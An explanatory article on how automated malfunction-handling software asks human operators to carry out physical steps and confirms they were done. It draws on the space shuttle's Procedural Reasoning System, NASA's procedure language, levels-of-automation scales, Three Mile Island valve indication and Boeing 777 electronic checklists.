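# When software asks operators to act and waits for confirmation: human-in-the-loop control in automated malfunction handling

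## What does it mean for software to ask an operator to act and wait?

In human-in-the-loop malfunction handling, software and people share the work of dealing with a machine's faults. The software monitors the machine, diagnoses the fault and selects a remedy. A human operator carries out some or all of the physical steps, such as moving a switch, closing a valve or pressing a button. The software then has to wait for the operator and needs a way to detect whether the step happened.

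Georgeff and Ingrand's *Monitoring and Control of Spacecraft Systems Using Procedural Reasoning* describes an early example, a program for handling faults in the space shuttle's Reaction Control System, the small jets that turn the craft in space. When a drop in pressure sets off an alarm, the program first tests whether a pressure regulator has failed or the system has a leak. If it finds a leak, it asks the astronauts to close all the valves in the leaking system and waits until the panel indicators show them closed. Then it checks the pressure in each section in turn to find where it is still falling. Georgeff and Ingrand tested the program on a simulator they had built, and wrote that critical research problems remained before it would be reliable enough for real missions.

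### The request-and-confirm loop

The shuttle program took its steps from the malfunction procedures in NASA's manuals. Each procedure is a prescribed series of tests and actions for diagnosing a fault and containing or repairing it. When the procedure is on paper, a person carries out every step, which is slow. *Managing Life Support Systems Using Procedures* (Kortenkamp, Bonasso and Schreckenghost, 2007) describes a space station procedure that is nineteen pages long. In the first step, the operator must go through several screens to find one button, press it and verify that the reading has changed to "Cl", for closed.

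An electronic checklist shows such steps on a screen and tracks which ones are complete. Nuclear engineers use the term computerized procedure system, which covers everything from a scanned manual to software that carries out whole procedures. How much the software can do depends on its connections to the machine. Sensors measure things such as pressure or the position of a valve, and actuators move parts such as the valve itself. Software with sensors but no usable actuator can diagnose a leak but can only ask an operator to respond to it.

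The whole loop runs as follows:

1. Detect: a sensor reading crosses a limit and raises an alarm.
2. Diagnose: the software runs tests to separate faults that look alike, including the possibility that the sensor is broken and the machine is fine.
3. Request: the software instructs the operator to carry out a particular physical action.
4. Act: the operator does it, or does something else, or does nothing.
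5. Confirm: the software looks for evidence of the action, which may be the operator's word, a sensed position or an observed effect.
6. Continue or fall back: with confirmation the software goes on to the next step. Without it, the software eventually stops waiting and repeats the request, raises a warning, tries another remedy or gives up.

The timeout is the longest time the software waits. In the shuttle program, it was 10 seconds for a valve indicator that had not settled.

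Kortenkamp and colleagues built most of this loop into a language for writing procedures. One kind of instruction asks a crew member to manipulate a device by hand. Another waits until a stated condition becomes true or a set time runs out. A step can also have pre-conditions, which must hold before it begins, and post-conditions, which must hold when it ends. The step fails if any of these conditions is false.

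A procedure with a timeout needs separate instructions for leaving the machine in a safe state when time runs out. Kortenkamp and colleagues sketch a procedure for filling part of a water recycler, with a limit of 60 seconds. The procedure opens a water valve, waits for a signal that the loop is full, and then closes the valve. If the 60 seconds run out during the wait, the procedure aborts as a failure and never closes the valve. The sketch is deliberately simple, and a real system would presumably have another procedure to handle this.

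In engineering, a safe state is a condition that a system can hold without further action while it waits for help. For example, *A Levels-of-Automation Framework for Computerized Procedure Systems in Small Modular Reactors* (Choi and Kim, 2026) cites SMART, a Korean reactor design whose passive cooling is meant to remove heat for 72 hours after shutdown with no corrective action by operators. A person in cardiac arrest has no safe state, so a defibrillator that waits for a bystander uses up some of the few minutes in which a shock does the most good.

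### Command, position and effect

Suppose the software asks an operator to close a valve because of a leak. This involves three separate events: someone gives the command by setting the switch to "closed", the valve reaches the closed position, and the leak stops, which is the intended effect.

Any of these can fail to follow from the one before. A valve can jam after the switch moves, or it can close while the leak continues because the hole is on the other side of the valve. Pressure that stops falling can also mislead, since it could mean either that the leak has stopped or that the tank is empty.

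Each switch on the shuttle's panel had a talkback beside it, an indicator that reported the valve's position, while the switch showed only the position commanded. Georgeff and Ingrand note that the two can disagree because the valve has jammed or because the control or feedback circuit is faulty. The talkback is therefore better evidence of the valve's position than the switch, but it can also fail.

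The best-known case of people mistaking a command to a valve for the valve's actual position is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant on 28 March 1979. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a relief valve opened correctly to lower the pressure in the reactor's cooling system, but then stuck open. Control room instruments indicated that it was closed, so the staff did not realize that cooling water was pouring out through it as steam.

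An NRC review of relief valves in plants by the same manufacturer explains why the instrument was wrong. The "position indicator" showed only whether the valve's solenoid, the electromagnet that operates it, had power, so it indicated the command sent to the valve rather than the valve's actual position. The Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) lists this among the root causes of the accident and concludes that a "command to close" signal is not an adequate proxy for the valve's position.

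The same NRC review counted about 150 times that these relief valves had operated, including three when they had stuck open. An operator who read the solenoid light as showing the valve's position would therefore have been right about 49 times out of 50, often enough to learn to trust the light.

Two better methods are to sense the valve's position directly and to detect the effect of its opening. US regulations now include a paragraph on "direct indication of relief and safety valve position", which is listed in the NRC's *References and Guidance*. *Acoustic monitoring of relief valve position* describes tests of the second method, in which engineers attached acoustic sensors to six types of relief and safety valve and recorded the noise of steam flowing through them. The acoustic level was between 100 and 1,000 times greater with the valves open than with them shut. Such a sensor does not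 depend on the solenoid circuit, so a fault in the circuit cannot affect its reading.

### Why a person does the physical step

The simplest reason for software to ask an operator to act is that no actuator exists for the task. Kortenkamp and colleagues state that a person must carry out any part of a procedure that has no electronic command. For example, an operator has to turn a manual valve by hand unless someone fits a motor to it.

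Their second reason for handing a step to the operator is that some steps have no instrument that could show whether they succeeded. The software might be able to send the command, but it would have no way to find out what happened next. The operator is therefore needed to observe the result as much as to carry out the step. When the software hands over a step for this reason, the operator's word may be the only confirmation it gets.

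In other cases, software asks an operator to act because rules require it. In *Guidance for Human-system Interfaces to Automatic Systems*, written for NRC safety reviewers, O'Hara, Higgins and colleagues (2010) give the general principle that personnel should be in charge of automation and able to redirect it, stop it and take over from it. The space station software applied the same idea by letting users choose which steps to automate, but only within a level of autonomy that someone had authorized beforehand.

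A task may also stay with a person because automating it would cost more than paying the operator, an approach Inagaki (2003) describes in *Adaptive Automation* as "economic allocation". In "leftover allocation", which Inagaki also describes, designers automate everything they can and people get what remains. The objection to both is that they ignore what people are good at and may leave operators unsure whether a given task is theirs or the machine's.

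That objection is especially strong here, because a request to close a valve may come to an operator who has only been watching for hours. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) observed that automation was creating more and more jobs with "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do". People in such jobs have to carry out the steps that a malfunction procedure leaves to the operator, just when something has gone wrong.

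### Person acts, consent and veto

Even when the software has an actuator, a person can keep a say in its use. People usually describe the options with a scale of levels of automation, which goes back to *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978). Sheridan's simplified 1992 version, which Inagaki reproduces, has ten levels, from level 1, where the computer offers no assistance, to level 10, where it decides everything and ignores the human. Three neighbouring levels in the middle matter most for malfunction handling.

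| Arrangement | Who moves the device | What happens if the operator does not respond | Level on the 1992 scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person acts | The operator, at the software's suggestion | Nothing | 4 |
| Consent | The software, once the operator approves | Nothing | 5 |
| Veto | The software, unless the operator objects in time | The action goes ahead | 6 |

Defibrillators exist on both sides of this divide. According to the US Food and Drug Administration's page *Automated External Defibrillators (AEDs)*, both semi-automated and fully automated models analyse the heart's rhythm. If the rhythm calls for a shock, the semi-automated model prompts the user to press a button, while the fully automated one delivers the shock without user intervention. Pressing the button is a form of consent, because the device produces and delivers the shock, though the bystander surely experiences the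 press as a physical action. The fully automated model is beyond the veto row, at level 7 or higher.

Choi and Kim place the "tipping point" at the move from the operator acting to the operator consenting, because that is when the software first gains the power to act and the operator turns from a controller into an approver. That fairly describes how the job changes, but for software that waits, the move from consent to veto seems bigger. An operator who has fainted, left the room or missed the message still blocks the action under consent but permits it under veto.

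The official terms can leave it unclear whether software waits for an operator's approval. The NRC's guidance uses five levels: manual, shared, operation by consent, operation by exception, and autonomous. Choi and Kim take "exception" to mean that the software acts unless the operator rejects the action within a set time. O'Hara and colleagues take it to mean that the software does everything except in specified circumstances, when operators must approve the critical decisions. If an operator didn't respond in those circumstances, the software would act under Choi and Kim's definition but not under O'Hara's, so anyone who reads that a plant runs "by exception" needs to know which is meant. Choi and Kim work from Revision 3 of the NRC's guidelines. O'Hara, Fleger and colleagues (2026) have since produced Revision 4, *Human-System Interface Design Review Guidelines*.

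It is also hard to place the shuttle program from the start of this section on a single scale, because it read the sensors, made the diagnosis and chose the remedy without help, but could not close a valve. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) addressed this problem by dividing automation into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and implementing it. Designers can set a separate level for each. By this scheme, the shuttle program is highly automated in the first three functions but not in the last, and the wait for the operator falls between selection and implementation.

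### Waiting too long and going ahead too soon

Every timeout trades one danger against another. If the software waits too long for a person, the harm may occur before anyone acts, so some actions never go to an operator. O'Hara and colleagues generally want people in charge, but they accept that automation must take over actions that people cannot perform reliably in the time allowed, and that it may have to step in when people have failed to act. Their example is the scram, the emergency shutdown of a reactor.

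People can also respond at once and still miss a step. In 1995 the pilots of a Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia, got a warning that they were about to hit the ground and immediately began to climb. They did not retract the speed brake, which they had extended for their descent, and the aircraft crashed. Inagaki argues that automatic retraction of the brake could have prevented the crash, since it is hard to imagine a pilot wanting full thrust and the speed brake together.

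The opposite danger is that the software acts without a person and is wrong. The collision-avoidance system on airliners tells pilots to climb or descend, and they are supposed to start within 5 seconds. Inagaki notes that the system occasionally issues these instructions unnecessarily, and that pilots may disregard one if they are sure it is mistaken. A system that flew the manoeuvre itself would avoid the delay, but pilots would lose the chance to reject a mistaken instruction before the aircraft acted on it.

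Software can also proceed too soon without moving anything, by treating an unconfirmed step as done. The shuttle program's search for the leak depended on closed valves to keep the sections apart. If one valve had stayed open while the program continued, two connected sections would have lost pressure together, and the program could have identified the intact one as the source of the leak.

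## How does the software make a request and wait for the result?

Georgeff and Ingrand built their shuttle program on the Procedural Reasoning System (PRS), a general system for following procedures that SRI International, a research institute in California, had developed over several years. In PRS, a request to an astronaut and the wait that follows it are both ordinary steps in a stored procedure.

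### Beliefs, goals, procedures and intentions

PRS keeps a database of statements about the machine's current state. Its developers call these statements beliefs, and they can be wrong or out of date. Each belief is written in logic; for example, `(position v1 cl)` means that valve v1 is closed.

A goal is something for the program to bring about or find out. PRS writes a goal as one of these statements with an operator in front:

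| Operator | Symbol | Meaning when the statement is "valve v1 is closed" |
|---|---|---|
| Achieve | `!` | Get valve v1 closed |
| Test | `?` | Find out whether valve v1 is closed |
| Wait until | `^` | Leave this task alone until valve v1 is closed |
| Conclude | `=>` | Record in the database that valve v1 is closed |

Each stored procedure has an invocation condition and a body. The invocation condition states when the procedure applies. This can be when a particular goal appears or when PRS's beliefs change, for instance because an alarm has gone off. The body is a diagram of arrows, each labelled with a goal. PRS carries out the procedure by achieving the goals in order along a path from the start of the diagram to an end.

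When PRS chooses a procedure, the procedure becomes an intention, a task that the program has taken on for now or for later. PRS can have many intentions at once. In each cycle, it looks for procedures that match its current beliefs and goals, adds the ones it chooses to its intentions, and carries out one step of one intention. A new alarm therefore has to wait only for the current step to finish, which takes much less time than a whole procedure.

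The achieve operator specifies a result but not how to reach it. Georgeff and Lansky (1985) illustrate why this matters in *Development of an Expert System for Representing Procedural Knowledge*, a report to NASA on an earlier version of the system. They write that a recent shuttle flight had aborted because of an instruction to close a manifold, a section of piping that feeds the jets. The shuttle's software had a record that the manifold was already closed, but all its procedures for closing a manifold assumed an open one, so it could not move past the instruction. In PRS, a goal succeeds immediately if the database already contains the result, and the program makes no request.

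That spares the operator some pointless requests, but it makes PRS depend heavily on the database being accurate. If the database wrongly lists a valve as closed, PRS will never prompt anyone to close it.

NASA's malfunction manuals supplied most of the procedures, but these could not be copied directly because the manuals gave actions without reasons, and PRS needs the purpose of each step. Georgeff and Lansky expected to get the missing reasons by interviewing mission controllers and engineers. In one step, for example, the astronaut sets a manifold's switch to "closed", and for one type of manifold a setting on the computer console must also change. Georgeff and Lansky wrote these as two procedures with the same goal, a closed manifold, and PRS picks the one that fits the manifold.

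They also reported that no malfunction procedure was appropriate in about 10 to 20 percent of cases, so no such program could cover them. In those cases, the controllers, engineers and astronauts had to work out a test from first principles.

### Separating the procedures from the switches

For the shuttle, Georgeff and Ingrand ran two copies of PRS that exchanged messages. One copy, called RCS, held the malfunction procedures, much as they appear in the manuals. The other, called INTERFACE, dealt with sensors, switches and talkbacks, and it made the requests to the astronauts. (RCS is also NASA's abbreviation for the reaction control system, the actual thrusters, and Georgeff and Ingrand concede that the name is somewhat misleading for a piece of software.)

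RCS works only with pressures and valve positions. To get a pressure, it queries INTERFACE, which works out the value from the reliable sensors and from which valves are open. To get a valve closed, RCS sends INTERFACE the goal of closing it and waits for a reply.

Georgeff and Ingrand say the split makes the procedures clearer by not filling them with cross-checks. Nothing in RCS depends on whether a person or a motor moves the valve, so engineers who added an actuator later would also only need to change INTERFACE.

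### Closing one valve

Each switch on the shuttle's panel moved two valves, one for the fuel and one for the oxidizer that burns with it. The switch could be set to open, close or GPC (general-purpose computer), which gave the shuttle's computers control of the valves. If the two valves did not move together, the talkback showed a striped pattern called a barberpole.

A valve took about 2 seconds to move. During that time the talkback disagreed with the switch and also passed through the barberpole, so every normal closure looked briefly like a fault. Here is how the program handled one, using the valve that isolates the oxidizer tank in the forward thrusters:

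1. RCS sends INTERFACE a message with the goal of having the valve closed.
2. The message triggers a procedure called "Open or Close Valve". INTERFACE looks up which switch and talkback belong to the valve and asks the astronaut to set the switch to "closed".
3. The astronaut moves the switch. The talkback still shows "open", because the valve has barely started to move. This mismatch triggers a second procedure, which checks for a switch problem.
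4. A fraction of a second later, the talkback changes to the barberpole, which triggers a third procedure.
5. The second and third procedures both suspend themselves. The barberpole procedure will wake when the talkback and the switch agree, or when 10 seconds have passed.
6. If the talkback settles on "closed", INTERFACE reports to RCS that the valve has closed, and the checking procedures disappear from the list of tasks. If the barberpole is still there after 10 seconds, INTERFACE warns the astronaut or a mission controller.

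The checking procedures are designed to fail when nothing is wrong. The barberpole procedure waits 10 seconds, about five times as long as the valve should need, and its last step then tests whether the stripes are still showing. Normally they aren't, so the test fails, the procedure fails with it, and no one is alerted.

The software waits for the talkback in keeping with Georgeff and Lansky's earlier general rule that the system never assumes an action has achieved its goal. Whatever carries out the action must either assert that the goal has been achieved or run a test to check.

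If the goal fails, the calling procedure cannot continue along that arrow unless PRS finds another way to achieve the goal. When several stored procedures serve the same goal, PRS can try each in turn until one works or all have failed.

### If the astronaut does nothing

The 10-second check does not cover an astronaut who never touches the switch. If that happens, the switch and the talkback both still show "open", so they agree and no barberpole appears. Neither checking procedure would start, so only a time limit in "Open or Close Valve" itself could detect the problem.

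It is unclear whether that procedure limited how long the astronaut had to act. Georgeff and Ingrand write that INTERFACE asks the astronaut to move the switch and, once it has moved, waits for the talkback. They give no time limit for moving the switch. Their diagram of the procedure does contain a timed wait for the valve's position, with one exit that reports failure to RCS and another that reports success. If the timed wait began with the request, the procedure would eventually have reported a failure when an astronaut did nothing, but if it began only after the switch moved, the program could have waited forever for the astronaut to act.

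Ingrand and Georgeff (1990), in *Managing Deliberation and Reasoning in Real-Time AI Systems*, mention the same wait. They say that some procedures have to wait for astronauts to flip a switch and that these waits do not block the rest of the program, but they give no time limit either. PRS could certainly have expressed one, since the barberpole procedure waits until the readings agree or the time is up.

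Silence can also be a problem when the software asks for information. In the 1985 version, one procedure asks the user whether usage levels in a thruster system are high. The procedure that depends on the answer requires that usage not be high. PRS tests this by trying to show that usage is high, and if the attempt fails, it concludes that usage is not high. This rule, called negation as failure, works well if the user types "no". But if a question ever failed because nobody answered it, PRS would reach the same conclusion.

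### Doing other work while waiting

When a task makes a request, PRS suspends that task until the result arrives and carries on with the others, so that one slow response doesn't hold up everything else in an emergency.

Georgeff and Ingrand (1989), in *Decision-Making in an Embedded Reasoning System*, distinguish three states for a task. An active task can run as soon as its turn comes. A suspended task does not run until something explicitly activates it. A conditionally suspended task becomes active when a specified condition, such as "the talkback shows closed", becomes true. A task that is waiting for an operator is conditionally suspended.

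By default, when a task wakes up, PRS suspends whatever it was doing and runs that task immediately. This lets PRS react quickly to the event the task was waiting for, but the rule is crude, because an astronaut flipping a switch for some minor job could interrupt the search for a leak.

To prevent this, PRS has metalevel procedures, which manage its other procedures. Like the others, they have a body and an invocation condition, but they act on the program's own goals and tasks. They can reorder tasks or choose between several procedures that apply at the same time. Without a metalevel procedure to guide the choice, PRS picks one of the applicable procedures at random.

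Georgeff and Ingrand labelled certain procedures in the shuttle program as safety handlers, and a metalevel procedure put all of them ahead of other work. Their example of why this order matters begins when a pressure sensor on an oxidizer tank jams at 170 psi (pounds per square inch). A second sensor correctly shows the tank's actual pressure of 245 psi, which is normal.

The false reading sets off a low-pressure alarm. RCS then requests the tank's pressure from INTERFACE to check whether the alarm is valid. Meanwhile, INTERFACE has detected that the two sensors disagree. If it answered RCS first, it would average the two readings and report about 207 psi, which matches neither sensor's reading nor the tank's actual pressure.

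The sensor check runs first because it is a safety handler. INTERFACE waits a few seconds in case the mismatch is temporary, then rejects the sensor whose reading is outside the normal limits, as astronauts and mission controllers did. It answers RCS only after this check, with 245 psi, and RCS concludes that the alarm was false. The discovery triggers another procedure, for a flight rule. The broken sensor also warns the shuttle's computers of excess pressure, so under the rule that protection no longer counts as available.

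Ingrand and Georgeff also worked out how long PRS can take to notice a new event. Let *p* be the longest time that any single step takes, *n* the largest number of events that can arrive in a second, and *t* the time it takes to find the procedures that apply to one event. During a reaction delay of *R* seconds, up to *nR* events arrive, and sorting them takes *nRt* seconds. The longest possible delay is therefore

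*R* = *p* + *nRt*, which gives *R* = *p* / (1 − *nt*).

The formula holds only if *nt* is less than 1, that is, if the program can sort events faster than they arrive. If steps take up to 1 second, five events arrive each second and each event takes a tenth of a second to sort, PRS would notice every event within 2 seconds. The 1-second limit is realistic, because Ingrand and Georgeff found it quite satisfactory for the shuttle, but the other two numbers are only illustrative.

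This guarantee covers noticing an event but doesn't limit how long the full response takes. Ingrand and Georgeff also measured response times, but found them very hard to interpret because so many of the procedures spend their time waiting for something outside the program, such as a drop in pressure or an astronaut's response.

### The failed regulator

The helium system that pushes propellants out of their tanks is a longer example of how requests and waits fit together. Regulators reduce the helium's pressure from about 3,000 psi to about 245 psi before it reaches the propellant. Each tank has two helium lines, A and B, with separate regulators and valves, so that one line can replace the other.

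Suppose the regulator on line A of the fuel system fails. The pressure rises and sets off alarms at 300 psi. RCS requests the latest pressure from INTERFACE, which first finishes checking that the sensors are working properly. When INTERFACE confirms that the pressure is above 300 psi, RCS starts a procedure for an overpressurized propellant tank.

The goal of this procedure is to have the valves on both lines closed, since both are sometimes open. Here the valve on line B is already closed, so that goal succeeds without a request. For line A, INTERFACE asks the astronaut to close the valve, as described above. The procedure concludes that regulator A has failed, and another procedure opens the valve on line B so that its regulator can take over.

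The last step is to set the switch for line B to GPC, which returns the valve to the control of the shuttle's computers. This has to wait until the pressure drops below 300 psi, because above that the computers would automatically shut the valve again. RCS therefore requests a report from INTERFACE when the pressure has dropped, suspends the task and continues with other work. When the report arrives, RCS resumes the task and the switch is set to GPC.

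In the paper procedure, the astronaut had to wait for the pressure to fall and then remember to move the switch. The software monitors the pressure and keeps track of the pending step, so the astronaut only has to act at the right moment. This may well be more valuable than fast diagnosis, because people waiting for a number to change during an emergency tend to turn to other tasks. Georgeff and Ingrand mention no time limit for this wait. If the pressure never fell, the task would stay suspended and the switch would never go to GPC.

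Georgeff and Lansky describe an even longer wait. One leak procedure has the astronauts feed the rear thrusters from the tanks of another engine system. They must restore the normal connection before the shuttle leaves orbit, which may be much later. PRS could record the unusual connection in its database and use a procedure that starts automatically when the shuttle is about to leave orbit.

### What the tests covered

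Georgeff and Ingrand built a simulator that could imitate stuck valves, leaks, failed regulators and false sensor readings. Ingrand and Georgeff describe a test run of about six minutes on a Sun workstation that included a failed pressure sensor, a regulator failure with both regulators open, and a leaking manifold. The delays in noticing events and finding the right procedures all stayed under a second, and the program could have run the same scenarios at three times real speed.

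They also report, without giving figures, that mission controllers who evaluated the system found that PRS carried out procedures much faster than an astronaut or a controller could. We can also learn little about requests from this comparison, because the simulator itself responded to the switch changes that INTERFACE requested. Neither paper reports how long real people took to carry out a request, or how often they moved the wrong switch.

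At the time, testing was under way at NASA's Johnson Space Center. *Reaction control system/remote manipulator system automation* (Hiers, 1990) describes a plan to test PRS there on malfunctions of the shuttle's robot arm, using a high-fidelity simulator, and to judge whether it might suit a future space station. The abstract gives no results.

### Finding a plan when no procedure fits

PRS can only follow procedures that someone has written, and there may be none for a combination of several faults. In *Model-Based Reasoning for Complex Flight Systems*, Balduccini and Gelfond describe USA-Advisor, a program for the same thrusters that works out the steps itself. They designed it for the shuttle's flight controllers.

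The controller enters the known faults and the manoeuvre the shuttle needs to make. USA-Advisor then uses a model of the plumbing and wiring to search for a sequence of switch movements and computer commands that will get the right jets ready to fire. It can also check a plan the controller has made by hand. The search covers more than 200 possible actions but usually takes seconds. Some problems with many faults took hours until Balduccini and Gelfond added rules of thumb such as "do not open a valve before there is pressure behind it".

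They call USA-Advisor's plans provably correct, which means correct according to its model. In the model, moving a switch moves its valve unless someone has recorded a fault in the valve, the switch or the circuit. USA-Advisor does not wait for a talkback, so a crew following its plan would still need a loop like the one in PRS to find out whether each step had worked. If a step failed, an additional module could help explain why. It uses the actions so far and what people observed afterwards to find the smallest set of faults that would account for the observations. Work to deploy the program at United Space Alliance was under way when Balduccini and Gelfond wrote.

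### A procedure that people and software can both follow

In 2007, according to Kortenkamp and colleagues, NASA staff still wrote the shuttle and space station procedures in Microsoft Word and carried them out by hand on separate displays. Ground controllers did most of this work for the station, and sent thousands of commands a year to its life support systems alone. So the operator of a spacecraft system is often someone on Earth, and communication delays would make this arrangement unwieldy on longer missions.

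Their alternative was the Procedure Representation Language (PRL), mentioned earlier. A PRL procedure looks to the crew much like the existing ones but also contains what software needs to carry it out. Procedure authors do not have to write the code themselves. A set of tools called the Procedure Integrated Development Environment (PRIDE) was meant to let them build a procedure graphically from a palette of commands and readings, try it on a simulation, and see it as the crew would.

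PRL has several kinds of instruction for dealing with people and the results of their actions. A *physical device* instruction is the request for a person to handle equipment by hand, and a *manual* instruction is a request for a person to issue a command. An *input* instruction collects information from a person or a sensor. A *verify* instruction, which appears in a later version of the language, checks for a particular reading. An *ensure* instruction also checks a reading, but sends a command to correct the value if it is wrong, rather like the achieve operator in PRS.

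A *wait* instruction can end because its time has run out, so the end of the wait does not show that the expected change has happened. To close a valve as the shuttle program did, a procedure writer could use a physical device instruction to make the request, a wait of up to 10 seconds for the position to read "closed", and then a verify instruction to check whether the valve closed or the time ran out. Without the verify instruction, the procedure might continue with the valve still open.

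Conditions can apply to a whole procedure, to a step or to a smaller block of instructions. The earlier account of PRL has five kinds:

| Condition | When the software checks it | What happens if it is false |
|---|---|---|
| Start condition | Before the work begins | The software waits |
| Pre-condition | Once the start condition is true | The work fails immediately |
| Invariant condition | All the way through | The work fails |
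| End condition | All the way through | The work continues until it becomes true |
| Post-condition | When the work is over | The work counts as failed |

The software waits for a start condition to become true, but it does not wait for a pre-condition. Waiting may make sense if the coolant is not flowing yet, but there may be no point if the tank is empty. Invariant conditions are useful while a person is carrying out a request, because the situation can change before they reach the valve. If an invariant becomes false, the procedure fails instead of waiting for an action that no longer makes sense.

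Long waits affect people as well as software. Kortenkamp and colleagues give the example of an hour-long step during which the user starts a second procedure. When the step ends, the software has to notify the user. PRS can resume a suspended task where it left off, but the user has to find a good place to stop the second procedure, return to the first and work out where it had got to.

### Manual, consent and automatic

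In *Adjustable Autonomy with NASA Procedures*, Schreckenghost, Bonasso and colleagues explain how a user can make each step or instruction manual, automated or subject to consent. A procedure's setting applies to all of its steps, and a step's setting applies to all of its instructions, except those that have their own setting.

The procedure's author decides whether each instruction can be carried out only by a person, only by the software, or by either. For the last kind, called "mixed", the author has to write both a manual and an automatic method, and the user chooses between them before the procedure starts.

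Writing both the manual and the automated method for each step takes more work at first, but it saves more work later. NASA certifies its procedures and would have to certify them again if the text changed. Because the certified version already includes both methods, controllers can start with every step manual and automate one at a time as they come to trust the software.

The setting also determines what the software does when a step comes up:

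- For a manual step, it tells the person that it is time to act and asks them to report when they have finished. The person can also cancel the step, which ends the procedure.
- For a consent step, it asks for permission. If the answer is yes, it treats the step as automated. If the answer is no, it stops the procedure and exits.
- For an automated step, it sends the command and watches the readings for evidence that the command had the intended effect. Only then does it mark the step as complete.

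Stopping the whole procedure because of one refusal seems drastic, particularly for a mixed step, which can also be done manually. A controller who doubts a single command might prefer to do that step by hand and let the software continue, but they would have to foresee the problem and set the step to manual in advance.

The three settings also differ in what counts as confirmation. An automated step needs a reading, but a manual step can be complete because someone said so. The shuttle program was stricter and checked the talkback regardless of what the astronauts told it. Kortenkamp and colleagues envisioned a middle way, a "procedure tracker" that uses sensor readings to work out which step a person has reached and asks the person when the readings are not enough.

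### The power-switch test

Schreckenghost and colleagues tried the system on a fault in the space station's electrical supply. When a power switch trips, everything downstream of it loses power. The malfunction procedure looks for the cause and closes the switch again if that is safe. A second procedure then restores the affected part of the network. The team wrote both procedures in PRL and ran the malfunction procedure on a detailed simulation of the station called "ISS in a Box".

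The procedure was run twice, first with all sixteen steps manual, as they were on the real station, and then with eight of them automatic. The software took the correct diagnostic path both times. The text of the procedure did not have to change between the runs, which was the main result the test was meant to show.

The second run seemed faster because a person no longer had to click through to the right display before reading a value or sending a command. Schreckenghost and colleagues call this evidence anecdotal and give no times. They also say that automation reduces the potential for human error, which is plausible for steps that a person no longer performs, but they did not count errors. The test supports the claim that one procedure can serve both people and software, but it does not show how well people carry out the eight steps they still perform. The work dates from the late 2000s,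 so it does not show what NASA's crews use today.

Writing the procedures revealed a problem that the shuttle project had also met. An automated step has to include what must be true beforehand and which readings show that it has worked, but the written procedures often omitted this information because flight controllers learned it in training. "Close the switch" is enough for a person who knows what should happen next, whereas whoever writes the automated version has to specify what counts as success.

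The same team also used PRL to direct Centaur, a humanoid robot, with a delay of 5 to 10 seconds between the operator and the robot. In one procedure, the software waits until a person has checked that the robot's base is available, then sends the commands to move it. For the station, operators normally confirmed the effect of each command before sending the next. With Centaur, the team was exploring a way to queue several commands without confirming each one, so that the operator would not have to wait out the delay every time. This saves time, but other commands may already be queued behind a failed one when the operator learns of the failure.

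## How does the software know that the action was done and that it worked?

Software can confirm a requested action with three grades of evidence. The operator can report that it is done, a sensor can show the switch or valve in the right position, or the machine can respond as intended. The table below applies these to a request to close a valve because of a leak, with separate rows for a sensor on the switch and a sensor on the valve.

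| Evidence | Errors it can catch | Errors it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The operator reports that the valve is closed | The operator skipped the step or could not reach the valve | The operator moved the wrong switch, or reported the step out of habit; the valve jammed |
| A sensor shows the switch at "closed" | The operator moved the wrong switch, or none | The valve jammed |
| A sensor shows the valve at "closed" | All of those above | The sensor is faulty; a part of the valve has come loose; the leak is somewhere else |
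| The pressure stops falling | Any error that lets the leak continue | The tank is empty, or the leak stopped for some other reason |

Checking the effect catches the most errors but is the least specific test. If the pressure keeps falling, the problem could be the operator, the valve or the diagnosis, and weaker evidence helps to tell which. An operator standing at the valve may also notice things that no sensor measures, such as a stiff handle or water on the floor.

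### Ticked items and sensed items

The electronic checklist on the Boeing 777 uses both sensors and confirmation from the pilots. Sensors detect the positions of many switches and selectors, and a checklist line turns green when the setting is right. Pilots tick off the other lines by hand. For example, no sensor can detect whether two pilots have briefed each other, so the software relies on them to confirm it.

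*Safety Benefits of Electronic Checklists* (Boorman, 2001) lists fifteen problems that pilots have with paper checklists and the 777 checklist features that address them. Two of the problems, selecting the wrong switch and confirming an item that is not complete, call for sensing. In either case, the line for a sensed item does not turn green, and the message "CHECKLIST COMPLETE" does not appear.

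Even without sensors, an electronic checklist prevents some errors by keeping the pilots' place. In 1996 the captain of a DC-9 approaching Houston skipped a line about setting the hydraulic pumps to high. The flaps and landing gear then failed to extend normally, and the captain landed the aircraft with its wheels up. Boorman argues that a pilot using the 777's electronic checklist could not have skipped the line, because a box marks the current line and moves to the next incomplete item. That would be true even if pilots had to tick the line by hand, but a pilot who ticked it without moving the switch would have had the same problem unless the software could sense the switch's position.

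Boorman's other example is a crash in Detroit in 1987. The crew of an MD-80 were distracted while taxiing, skipped the Taxi checklist and never set the flaps for takeoff. The first officer read the checklist after it, but that one did not include flaps. The takeoff warning system also failed to alert them. The crash killed 154 people on board and two on the ground. The 777's software always displays the next checklist in the sequence, so it would have shown the Taxi checklist first. The flaps line would then have stayed incomplete until the flaps and slats, the movable surfaces on the wings, had reached their takeoff position. For this line, the software checks the surfaces themselves, which is better evidence than the position of the lever.

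### Boorman's estimate of accidents prevented

Boorman wanted to know how many past accidents an electronic checklist would have prevented. The search covered accidents from late 1978 to 2001 involving Western-built jets with two-pilot flight decks and at least 100 seats, or cargo aircraft of similar size. After an initial look at several hundred accidents, two analysts examined 81 closely.

For each accident, the analysts estimated the probability that the crew had made a checklist error. They put this at 1 if the records clearly documented an error, between 0.40 and 0.75 if an error was probable, and 0 if another explanation was equally plausible. They then estimated the probability that an electronic checklist would have prevented the accident, and multiplied the two probabilities to get that accident's contribution to the total number prevented. For example, if an error had a probability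 of 0.6 and the electronic checklist had a 0.5 chance of preventing the accident, it counted as 0.3 of an accident prevented.

The analysts did this for three versions of the checklist, of which only the 777's existed:

| Version | Estimated accidents prevented |
|---|---|
| No sensed items and no link to the aircraft's alerts | 8.3 |
| Sensed items and a link to the alerts, as on the 777 | 15.2 |
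| The same, plus an alert if the crew has not completed the checklist for takeoff or landing | 19.5 |

The second version does much better than the first, but it is unclear how much of the difference comes from sensing. The link to the alerts also matters, because it brings up the right checklist when something fails, while pilots using the first version have to find it in a menu. Boorman gives no separate figure for either feature. The third version deals with crews who never open the checklist and so would not see a line turn green.

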